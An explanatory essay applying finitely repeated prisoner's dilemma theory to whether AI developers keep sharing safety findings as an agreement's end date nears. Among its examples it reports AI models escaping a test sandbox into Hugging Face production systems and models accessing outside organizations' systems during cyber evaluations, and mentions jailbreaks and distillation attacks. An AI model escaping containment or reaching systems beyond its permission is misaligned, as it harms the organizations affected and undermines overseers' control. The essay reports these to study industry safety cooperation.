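# Does a known end date stop AI developers from sharing safety information?

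## What AI developers share and why an end date might matter

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete for the same customers and face many of the same dangers. Each makes *safety findings*, which are things it learns about a danger, flaw, incident or protective method that would help other developers avoid harm. A developer can share a safety finding with its rivals or *withhold* it from them.

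AI developers do share some safety information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, agreed in March 2025 to exchange certain kinds of findings. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

A well-known result in game theory gives a reason to doubt that such exchanges can last. It concerns two players who would both gain from cooperating, but who would each gain more by letting the other cooperate alone. If they know exactly how many times they will meet, on the theory's assumptions they will never cooperate. AI developers often have a date ahead of them, such as when an agreement runs out, a regulator reviews the rules or a new model goes on sale. Whether the result applies to them depends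 on what they share, what they lose by sharing it and what happens on the date.

### Five kinds of safety finding

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model gives answers its safeguards should block. The Frontier Model Forum recounts in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) that Anthropic has published several jailbreaks and that the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms.

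Other findings concern threat actors, who attack or abuse models. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and improve their own models. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators, which help other companies recognize such a campaign, with other AI labs. A finding like this is probably easy to share, since it embarrasses someone else and the recipients have their own reasons to want the campaigns stopped.

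Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability is more sensitive to share. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that they had promptly told the US government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not say whether they had shown each other the methods. A developer can evidently share part of a finding, since every rival now knows that the weaknesses exist and that researchers found them while testing new models.

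An internal incident is something that went wrong in a developer's own operations. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models and datasets, as Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

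Developers also share protective methods. The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* (2026) that it had used the 2025 agreement to develop practice documents and test datasets for dual-use prompts. These are requests that could as easily come from a researcher as from an attacker, such as questions about a virus or a software flaw.

### What sharing gives and what it costs

OpenAI's July disclosure is a good example of how one developer's safety information can help another. In response, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the real systems of outside organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in the tests, had left the connection open. Two of the three organizations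 had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), and so could not have reported the problem themselves. Anthropic then suspended every cyber test that might reach the public internet.

Anthropic encouraged other labs to search their records too. Six days later, Meta said that one of its models had hacked an outside organization during testing and blamed an error by its evaluation partner, as Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Although the timing does not prove that Meta searched its records because of Anthropic's post, Meta's disclosure suggests that developers have similar faults, which makes one developer's finding useful to another. OpenAI and Anthropic had acted on a similar idea in the summer of 2025, when they tested each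 other's public models for problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

A developer that shares safety information may lose lead time, the months by which it is ahead of its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this mathematically. A laboratory with proof that its AI model is dangerous can warn the public or stay silent, and a rival then chooses whether to speed up its own research. Dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival takes a warning partly as evidence that the laboratory is ahead. Being pursued hurts an advanced laboratory more than a less advanced one, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical cases, advanced laboratories report 18 percent of their dangerous findings and less advanced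 ones report 28 percent, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

Ding chose those numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not by estimating them from data. The paper's real-world case is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. Still, the rival in Ding's model learns only that a danger exists. A developer that shares the finding itself with competitors tells them more, so it presumably loses at least as much lead time.

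Sharing can also bring legal trouble. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned that an exchange quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties or liability. It added that companies will limit what they share if participating obliges them to report to regulators. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that competition authorities may object when rivals meet regularly to set standards, even safety standards.

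Embarrassment can also discourage developers from sharing. When Meta disclosed its incident, CBS News reported in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) that it was the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company's systems. A confidential exchange would spare a developer this publicity, but its competitors would still learn of the lapse.

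All these costs fall on the developer that shares, while much of the benefit goes to others. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a similar imbalance, because each laboratory counts only its own share of a hazard that all of them bear. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says this sort of competitive pressure could lead to a race to the bottom, in which companies develop models faster than they develop safeguards.

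### Two developers and eight quarters

In a simple example, developers A and B each make one safety finding a quarter for eight quarters, and both know from the start when the eight quarters end. Each quarter, they decide at the same time whether to share their findings. A developer that shares loses 1, which combines lost lead time, legal exposure and embarrassment, and the other developer gains 3. If both share, each has a net gain of 2.

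| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Game theorists call a single round of this kind the *stage game*. If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 1 by sharing and breaks even by withholding. Either way, A does better by 1 if it withholds, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get nothing, when they could have had 2 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each can shorten his own sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both informed.

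A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the stage game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both developers to withhold, since a developer that switched to sharing alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −1. Mutual sharing is not an equilibrium because either developer could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by withholding.

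When the game is repeated, a developer that withholds information can lose the other's cooperation in later quarters. In a *finitely repeated game*, the players play the stage game a fixed number of times, and they all know that number. A strategy is a plan for all eight quarters, and a developer's choice in one quarter can depend on what happened in earlier ones. For instance, A might share until B first withholds, then never share again. If both follow this plan, each earns 2 a quarter, or 16 over the two years, compared with 0 if neither ever shares. Taking turns would be worse than steady sharing, because the pair earns a total of 4 in a quarter when both share and only 2 when one does.

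A player's *continuation value* is what it expects to gain from all the rounds still to come. For a developer in quarter 1 that expects sharing to continue, this is 2 in each of the seven remaining quarters, or 14. Withholding in quarter 1 would gain it an extra 1 but put the 14 at risk, so it is better off sharing. By quarter 7, withholding puts only 2 at risk for the same extra 1. In quarter 8 there is nothing left to lose, so a developer that cares only about the payoffs in the table withholds. Withholding may then spread to quarter 7, because the 2 at risk there depended on both developers sharing in quarter 8.

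A plan that punishes withholding also requires the developers to notice it. In the example, each developer makes exactly one finding a quarter, so if B shares nothing in a quarter, A can infer that B withheld. Real findings don't arrive on a schedule, so developers have to rely on whatever signals they get. Under *public monitoring*, all players see the same signal of what each of them did, though it may be noisy. An outside body could provide this by publishing a quarterly count of every developer's contributions. Under *private monitoring*, each player gets its own signal and cannot see the others' signals. For example, a customer's remark might lead A's engineers to suspect that B had known of a flaw for months, and B might have no idea that they suspected anything.

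A developer may be silent about an incident because it hasn't found it yet. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it only after identifying a further set of transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Until then, Anthropic had no finding to share, and a competitor could not have told whether it was unaware of the incident or concealing it.

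### Three kinds of end date

Quarter 8 can stand for different events, the simplest being the expiry of an agreement. A *sunset clause* ends a law or agreement on a set date unless it is renewed, and any legal protection for those who share information under it may lapse the same day. In the example, every payoff after quarter 8 disappears unless A and B extend the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum gave no end date when it announced the 2025 agreement, so outsiders cannot identify its last quarter.

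A scheduled regulatory review is different because A and B are still rivals with new findings in quarter 9, though the rules they work under may change. A regulator could, for example, add compulsory incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes from voluntary sharing as a formal notification to a government authority. The payoffs in quarter 9 would then differ from those in the table. An approaching review may also give a developer reason to share more, in order to look responsible, and reason to keep quiet about anything that would count against it.

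During the *release window*, the weeks around a launch, a developer has the most to lose by telling rivals what it knows, but the release doesn't end their interaction. If the loss from sharing rises from 1 to 2, mutual sharing still leaves each developer with 1, but the gain from withholding doubles. If the loss exceeds 3, both do better when both withhold, so there is no dilemma that quarter. The loss falls again after the launch, then rises with the next model.

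Developers sometimes disclose a danger inside this window. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly. In the same announcement, it said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers and governments needed that information as much as rivals did, so the announcement is weak evidence about what a developer will share only with its competitors.

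### Five views of what the date does

The most pessimistic view is that a known end date stops sharing from the first quarter. Each developer expects no sharing in the last quarter, so it has no reason to share in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. A milder view is that sharing lasts until shortly before the end, because a developer that thinks its rival might reciprocate has a reason to keep sharing. Others doubt that the date is a real end, since the parties can renew the agreement and the same companies will keep dealing with each other elsewhere. The payoffs in the table may also be wrong, and sharing may benefit a developer even in quarter 8, for instance because its rivals' accidents harm it too. The remaining view is that hidden withholding matters more than the date, because a developer that can withhold a finding unnoticed has little reason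 to share it in any quarter.

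## The view that a known end date stops sharing from the start

On the most pessimistic view, A and B never share anything, although each would earn 16 over the two years if both shared throughout. The argument starts with the last quarter and works back to the first. Game theorists call this method *backward induction* and the result *unraveling*, because non-cooperation spreads from the last quarter to the earlier ones.

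### From quarter 8 back to quarter 1

Suppose A and B have reached quarter 8, the last quarter. Their payoffs from the first seven quarters are fixed, and neither will have a later chance to reward or punish the other. They are in effect playing the stage game once, so both withhold and get 0, regardless of how much they shared before.

In quarter 7, A can foresee that B will withhold in quarter 8 whether or not A shares now, so A's continuation value is 0 either way. A therefore compares only the payoffs of quarter 7, where withholding is better by 1. In quarter 6, both developers can foresee that neither will share in quarters 7 and 8, so they withhold again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to quarter 1. Even if A had shared in quarter 1, it would not have received the continuation value of 14 that it seemed to risk by withholding.

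The same argument works for a game with any known number of rounds, T. No rounds follow round T, so both developers play it as they would a single game, and withhold. In round T − 1, each expects 0 from the final round whatever it does now, so it withholds again. This reasoning repeats for round T − 2, and so on back to round 1. The result also holds if developers care less about future payoffs, because they expect 0 from later rounds either way.

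The proof shows that withholding in every quarter is the only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning the only set of strategies that remain best replies to each other from any point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects it to reach. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, shows that there is no Nash equilibrium with any sharing either, even though Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement that allows strategies to rest on threats a player would not carry out.

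The numbers in the table allow a short proof. Suppose an equilibrium included some sharing, quarter 5 was the last quarter in which either developer might share, and A was due to share then. A would get 0 in each of quarters 6, 7 and 8. If A instead withheld from quarter 5 onward, it would gain 1 in quarter 5. It would still get at least 0 in each later quarter, because a developer that withholds gets either 3 or 0. A would therefore gain by changing its own strategy, so this could not be an equilibrium.

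### Why better monitoring doesn't help

Developers often can't tell whether a rival is withholding a finding or has none to share. In a game with a known end, this doesn't change the result. Suppose A has only private and unreliable hints about what B did in the past. In quarter 8, A gets 1 more from withholding than from sharing, whether or not B shares, so withholding is A's best choice whatever A believes about earlier quarters. B can work this out without knowing which hints A received, so in quarter 7 B expects A to withhold in quarter 8 no matter what A sees in the meantime. The induction then proceeds as before. The quarter 5 proof also holds under private monitoring, because it doesn't depend on what either developer has observed.

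Perfect information wouldn't make developers share either. If an outside body published an exact count of every developer's contributions, A would know at once that B had withheld something in quarter 3, but A would have no way to punish B for it.

The reason is that the payoffs in the table allow no punishment worse than mutual withholding. A developer can always secure at least 0 by withholding, and the other can hold it to 0 by withholding too. Game theorists call this the *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. A expects to get 0 in quarter 8 whether or not B wants to punish it, so B can't deter A from withholding in quarter 7 by threatening to withhold in quarter 8. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that a threat about the final round can work if that round has more than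 one equilibrium, but the prisoner's dilemma has only one.

### When nobody knows which quarter is last

Now suppose that the exchange has no known end. Let w be the weight that a developer gives to a payoff next quarter compared with the same payoff now. The weight may be less than 1 because the developer is impatient, because the exchange might stop before next quarter, or both. A and B each plan to share until somebody withholds, and then never share again.

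If A keeps sharing, it expects

2 + 2w + 2w² + 2w³ + … = 2/(1 − w).

If A withholds now, it gets 3 this quarter and 0 in every later one. Sharing is at least as good when

2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, or 2 ≥ 3 − 3w, or w ≥ 1/3.

The threat is credible because once both expect permanent withholding, neither can gain by sharing alone. Below 1/3, no other plan would sustain sharing either, since permanent withholding is the harshest punishment available. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Rasmussen's game, players get 5 each when both cooperate and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, so the temptation to defect is larger and the threshold is 1/2.

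A weight of 1/3 is low. For a patient developer, it means that each quarter has a two-in-three chance of being the last, so the exchange lasts a quarter and a half on average. A and B could therefore sustain sharing in an exchange they expect to end within months, but not in one they know will last exactly eight quarters, or even eighty. They might still fail to share, because withholding in every quarter remains an equilibrium. A *folk theorem* gives conditions under which repetition makes almost any mutually beneficial outcome an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

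Uncertainty about the end date doesn't keep sharing going if everyone knows the latest possible date. Suppose A and B know only that the exchange will close by the end of quarter 8. If they reach quarter 8, they know it is the last, and the induction starts from there. The philosopher Gregory Kavka made this point in 1983, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which illustrates it with a shopkeeper and a customer. The shopkeeper can't make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so the two can't do business more than about a trillion times. If that limit were enough to start the induction, no customer could trust a shopkeeper.

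According to the encyclopedia's reply, a vague limit isn't enough for the standard argument. The argument assumes that the players know from the outset how likely the game is to continue after each round, and therefore exactly when that likelihood reaches zero. A shopkeeper and a customer don't know this, but two developers do if their agreement has a sunset clause that gives the end date.

Sharing can also unravel in a game that never ends. Benoît and Krishna describe an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the weight on the next round keeps falling toward 1/2 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If defecting against a cooperator pays 5, cooperation requires a weight of at least 3/5. The weight eventually falls below 3/5 and stays there, so cooperation unravels back to the first round. If defecting pays 4, cooperation requires a weight of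 at least 1/2. The weight always stays above that, so cooperation can survive if the weight falls slowly enough. In the developers' game, a weight that was sure to fall below 1/3 and stay well below it would have the same effect as an end date.

### The five premises

For A and B to withhold from the first quarter, five things have to be true:

- The stage game has only one equilibrium.
- The end date is *common knowledge*. Both developers know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. If B thought that A had overlooked the date, B might expect A to go on sharing in quarter 8 with a partner that had kept its word, and would have a reason to share in quarter 7.
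- Nothing that A and B do before the date affects what they gain or lose after it.
- Each developer knows the other's payoffs as well as its own. If A suspected that B actually preferred to share when A did, A might share to keep B willing, and models of reputation start from suspicions like this.
- Both developers reason all the way back. To withhold in quarter 8, A needs no opinion about B at all. In quarter 7, it has to believe that B will act in its own interest in quarter 8. In quarter 6, it has to believe that B believes the same about A. Each earlier quarter adds a layer, so the prediction for quarter 1 rests on seven of them.

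A sunset clause can easily make the end date common knowledge. A regulatory review or a model release fits the argument much less well, because A and B can still reward or punish each other afterwards for what they did in quarter 8.

### A hundred rounds and twenty towns

The American game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out the argument in 1957 for a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. They reported that every equilibrium leads to mutual defection in all 100, but wrote that they wouldn't play that way themselves. If they had to choose when to stop cooperating, they would probably pick a round in the nineties, depending on what they expected of the other player.

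The developers' game shows why that is tempting. Suppose B plans to share through quarter 7 as long as A does, and to withhold in quarter 8. If A copies this plan, it earns 14. A's best reply is to stop one quarter earlier, which earns 15. If A follows the theory and withholds from the start, it earns 3 in quarter 1 and nothing afterwards. Withholding from the start is therefore a very poor reply to a rival that is willing to share for a while, though it is the best reply to one that always withholds. But if B foresees that A will stop in quarter 7, B will want to stop in quarter 6, and the unraveling begins again.

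In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) coined the term "Luce and Raiffa conjecture" for the idea that reasonable people will cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Later experiments found that people often do cooperate in the early rounds, and *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) confirms this.

The German economist Reinhard Selten made the problem famous with a story about a chain store, which appeared in a working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), and then in a 1978 journal article. In Rasmussen's version, the chain has outlets in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. When a competitor enters, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. In a single town, the chain does better by sharing, so the competitor enters. With 20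 towns, one would expect the chain to fight the first competitor to frighten off the other 19.

Backward induction rules this out. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The competitor in town 19 knows that a price war there would not change what happens in town 20, so it has no reason to fear one. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Selten called the conflict between this conclusion and plausible behavior a paradox, and thought it helped clarify the same difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He thought that explaining what people do requires a theory of limited rationality.

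### Whether rational players would unravel

Selten attributed the problem to the limits of human reasoning. Researchers later disputed whether even perfectly rational players would follow the backward induction argument. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that they would whenever their rationality is common knowledge. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that the proof uses a set of possible states, each of which fixes every player's strategy. A player knows its own strategy but can only narrow the true state down to a group of possible states.

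Aumann's theorem covers games in which the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Much of the argument about it concerns the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). In one version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five one-dollar bills lie on a table. Ann and Bob take turns picking up one or two bills, with Ann going first, and the game stops when someone takes two or the bills run out. If both always take one, Ann ends with 3 dollars and Bob with 2. But when two bills are left, Bob would rather take both and finish with 3. Ann can foresee this, so she would take two on the turn before, and for the same reason Bob would take two on the turn before that. So Ann takes two bills at the start, and the game ends with three dollars still on the table.

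The critics argue that if Ann takes only one bill, Bob no longer has grounds to assume that she will act rationally on her next turn. The theorem implies that she wouldn't take just one if their rationality were common knowledge. Bob might then take one bill to see whether she does so again, and if Ann expects that, she does better by taking one. Similarly, A could share in quarter 1 and leave B wondering whether A is a developer that returns favors. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, lists Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden among those who found the assumptions behind backward induction implausible or even incoherent.

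In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that Aumann's theorem can't explain why keeping to a plan is rational. A rational player keeps to a plan because of what would happen if it departed from the plan, and Aumann insists that his theorem doesn't cover what players would do after a departure.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, replied that the objection is unsound and that he could avoid it in the centipede game. His new proof assumes only that players choose rationally on the turns they actually reach. If this rationality is common knowledge, there is a last turn that play could reach, and the player who moves then will stop the game. Unless that is the first turn of the game, the other player, who moves just before, knows this and would do better by stopping first, so play could not have gone that far.

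The same reasoning works for A and B, even though they choose at the same time. In the last quarter in which either could share while their rationality is common knowledge, a developer that shares knows that no sharing will follow. It also knows that withholding from then on would gain it 1 and lose it nothing, however the other responded, so sharing is not rational. This argument repeats the quarter 5 proof but relies on what the developers know instead of on equilibrium, and it requires no guess about how B would react to a surprise.

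In the developers' game, then, the critics have a stronger case against the premise than against the deduction. Common knowledge of rationality does rule out sharing, but two real companies may not have it, and they might lose it after a quarter in which one of them shared anyway. If A expects that sharing first will lead B to share for several quarters, A should share first.

Some later work suggests that the two sides were partly talking about different things. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann. Halpern (2016) showed in *Substantive rationality and backward induction* that both results are correct, because the two men differ in how they interpret the claim that a player would be rational if play reached a certain point. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem*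 (2011), an earlier critic of Aumann accepts that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" has a suitable meaning.

Pettit and Sugden objected that players who are rational now need not believe that they will still be rational in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* rebuilds the case for constant defection on a weaker assumption, that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that backward induction doesn't need common knowledge of rationality. For A and B, the seven layers of belief behind quarter 1 are enough.

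Seven layers of belief is still a lot to expect from two companies that only see each other from outside, but fewer are needed as the date approaches. In quarter 7, A only has to believe that B prefers a payoff of 3 to 2 and 0 to −1, and in quarter 8 it doesn't have to believe anything about B. If the payoffs in the table are right, someone who accepts all the critics' objections should still expect withholding in quarter 8, and probably in quarter 7.

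## The view that sharing lasts until shortly before the end

On a milder view, A and B share for most of the two years and stop in the last quarter or two. Its supporters accept that a developer with the payoffs in the table will withhold in quarter 8, but they deny that it must therefore withhold from quarter 1. The backward-induction proof assumes that each developer is certain about the other and always takes the best payoff it can get. Relaxing either assumption slightly can be enough to sustain sharing.

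### A rival that might reciprocate

The best-known model of this kind relies on doubt about a rival's motives. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that one player sees a small chance that the other follows *tit for tat*, a strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

In the developers' game, B might be a reciprocating developer, with a firm policy of sharing with anyone who shared with it the quarter before, even in quarter 8. Let p be the probability A assigns to this. Otherwise, B is self-interested and cares only about the payoffs in the table. A is self-interested too, and B knows it.

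Suppose both have shared up to quarter 7, so that two quarters remain. A self-interested B will withhold in both, since nothing it does in quarter 7 can persuade A to share in quarter 8. A has two plans worth comparing:

- A shares in quarter 7 and withholds in quarter 8. A reciprocating B shares both times, so A gets 2 and then 3. A self-interested B leaves A with −1 and then 0. A expects 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1.
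- A withholds in both quarters. A reciprocating B shares once and then stops, so A gets 3 and then 0. A self-interested B gives it nothing. A expects 3p.

Sharing in quarter 7 is at least as good when 6p − 1 ≥ 3p, which means that p is at least 1/3.

### Why a longer exchange needs less trust

A 1/3 chance that a commercial rival will reciprocate is a lot to assume, but a much smaller chance is enough when more quarters remain. A risks losing only 1, because it can stop sharing as soon as B withholds, while the possible reward grows with every remaining quarter. A self-interested B also has a reason to act like a reciprocating one.

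If B withholds in quarter 6, with p above 1/3, it gets 3, but A then knows that B is self-interested and never shares again. If B shares, it gets 2, A shares again in quarter 7, and B gets 3 by withholding then. Imitation therefore gives B 5 instead of 3, and the advantage is larger in earlier quarters. So both developers share through quarter 6, only A shares in quarter 7, and neither shares in quarter 8. A ends with a total of 11 and B with 15.

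When p is below 1/3, B can't imitate as reliably. If a self-interested B were sure to share in every quarter up to the sixth, A would learn nothing from its sharing. A would still put the chance below 1/3 in quarter 7 and would withhold, so B would gain nothing from imitating. In equilibrium, B therefore withholds in some earlier quarter with just enough probability that sharing in that quarter raises A's estimate to 1/3.

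For example, suppose p is 1/5 and a self-interested B shares half the time in quarter 5. Out of ten rivals, the two reciprocating ones would share, and so would four of the eight self-interested ones. So a rival that shares has a one-in-three chance of being a reciprocating one.

A still does better by sharing in quarter 5. There is a 6/10 chance that B shares too, in which case A gets 2 in quarter 5, 2 in quarter 6 and an expected 1 from the last two quarters. Otherwise A loses 1. A's expected total from sharing is therefore 2.6. If A withheld, it would have a 6/10 chance of getting 3 and would expect nothing afterwards, so its expected total would be 1.8.

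Repeating this reasoning back to quarter 1 gives the following pattern for an exchange of eight quarters.

| Chance p that B is reciprocating | Quarters in which both are sure to share | First quarter in which a self-interested B might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 7 |
| Between 1/9 and 1/3 | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| Between 1/27 and 1/9 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Between 1/81 and 1/27 | None | 1 |

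With two quarters to go, A will share only if p is at least 1/3. Every two extra quarters divide that threshold by three, so with eight to go it is only 1/81, or a little over 1 percent. But when p is that low, A takes a real risk from the start, because a self-interested B may withhold at once.

The length of the uncertain stretch depends on p, not on the length of the exchange. If p is 1/10, the stretch covers the last six quarters, whether the exchange lasts eight or eighty quarters.

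Kreps and colleagues proved something similar for prisoner's dilemmas in general. In every equilibrium of their game, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. A self-interested player who defects gets one large payoff and then nothing, because the other player now knows its motives. If it keeps cooperating, its expected payoff rises with the number of rounds left. Cooperating is therefore better when enough rounds remain, and the number needed depends only on the payoffs and on p. The doubting player can't defect often either, since it could have earned nearly the full cooperative payoff by not defecting.

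The limit they proved is loose, as they acknowledged. For one set of payoffs, it allows defection in the last ten rounds even if the opponent is certain to play tit for tat, when only the last round should be affected. With the developers' payoffs, p must exceed 5/6 before the general formula guarantees that a self-interested B starts by sharing. The much lower figures in the table come from solving this particular game. The model has some laboratory support. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested it directly and found that it predicted well.

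### What kind of doubt is enough

Kreps and colleagues also describe a case in which A knows that B is self-interested and not a reciprocating developer, but B isn't sure that A knows. B keeps sharing in the hope of deceiving A, and A pretends to be deceived because A benefits too. The same thing can happen if B knows that A knows, but A isn't sure that B does. Two companies that each know that the other is self-interested could therefore share until near the end, provided that this isn't common knowledge.

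Doubt about the length of the game can have the same effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. A sunset clause leaves little room for such doubt, but the date of a regulatory review might slip.

Some doubts don't prolong sharing, however. Suppose A suspects only that B prefers mutual sharing to taking advantage of A. Such a B would share in quarter 8 if it expected A to. But B knows that A will withhold, so B withholds too, and the sharing unravels as before. Kreps and colleagues found that this kind of doubt produces no cooperation if only one player has it. If both have it, they may cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also never start, because each cooperates only if it expects the other to.

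A policy of reciprocating by B is more useful to A than a preference for mutual sharing, because it guarantees that if A shares in quarter 7, B will share in quarter 8. It is also harder to believe, since B would have to share a finding in the final quarter, when it has nothing more to gain from A, only because A shared the quarter before.

### Settling for almost the best payoff

A and B might also share if both are purely self-interested and know it, as long as each accepts slightly less than the maximum profit. The American economist Roy Radner explored this possibility in a 1980 paper, reprinted as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009). The firms in his model settle for strategies close to their best response to the other firms. The result is an *epsilon-equilibrium*, in which no firm can gain more than a small amount,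 epsilon, by changing its own strategy. Radner found that such firms can keep up a cartel in an industry with a known end, if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms in it.

In the developers' game, suppose A and B both plan to share until the other withholds, which earns each of them 16. A can do best against this plan by withholding only in quarter 8, which earns it 17. Withholding a quarter earlier would earn it only 15. If both developers are willing to forgo a gain of 1 on top of 16, they can share to the end. Over eighty quarters, the gain they forgo would still be 1, but on top of 160.

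This sacrifice is small only when measured from the start of the exchange. In quarter 8, A chooses between 2 and 3, so withholding raises its remaining payoff by half. A company that ignored a 6 percent gain when planning two years ahead might well take a 50 percent gain. It might still share if picking out findings to withhold takes some effort, or if nobody reconsiders the plan.

Radner's approach explains how sharing could last until late in the exchange, but it gives no particular reason to expect a drop in quarter 7 or 8. If A and B both plan to stop after quarter 3, A can again gain exactly 1 by stopping one quarter before B. The tolerance that allows sharing through quarter 8 therefore also allows sharing to end after any other quarter, or never to begin.

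### Rules too simple to count the quarters

A developer could also keep sharing in the last quarter because it follows a simple rule. The mathematician Abraham Neyman developed this idea in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players want the best payoff and know everything about the game, but they can use only strategies of limited complexity.

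Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of possible strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Even over eight quarters, A has 2²⁵⁵ possible plans, a number with 77 digits.

Neyman measures a plan's complexity by the number of states in the smallest *finite automaton* that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit for tat needs two states, one for sharing and one for withholding. A plan to share until B withholds, and then never share again, also needs two.

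A plan to share through quarter 7 and withhold in quarter 8 needs eight states, because the machine must track the quarter. A machine with seven or fewer states that has shared seven times with a cooperative partner must have returned to an earlier state, so it keeps sharing. If neither developer can use more than seven states, sharing in all eight quarters is an exact equilibrium. A would like to withhold only in quarter 8, but no plan available to it does that, and withholding earlier would lower its total.

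Neyman showed that the limit can be far looser than this. Even if the number of states is the square or the cube of the number of rounds, an equilibrium with nearly full cooperation exists if the game is long enough. Machines of that size could easily count to the last round, so the equilibrium strategies have to use up their states in some other way. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that limiting only one of the two players in this way can be enough. If the limits on both grow exponentially with the number of rounds, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is impossible again.

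For A and B, this is the weakest of the explanations, because any company can put an expiry date in a calendar. Eight quarters may also be too short for the general theorem to apply. The seven-state example is closer to a developer whose safety staff share findings by routine, without anyone asking whether sharing still benefits the developer as the date approaches. That could happen in a large organization, but the developer would be overlooking the date rather than unable to count to it.

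### How a reputation wears away

A more serious objection to the reputation model is that it lets A see at once when B withholds information, whereas a real developer may be silent only because it has nothing to share.

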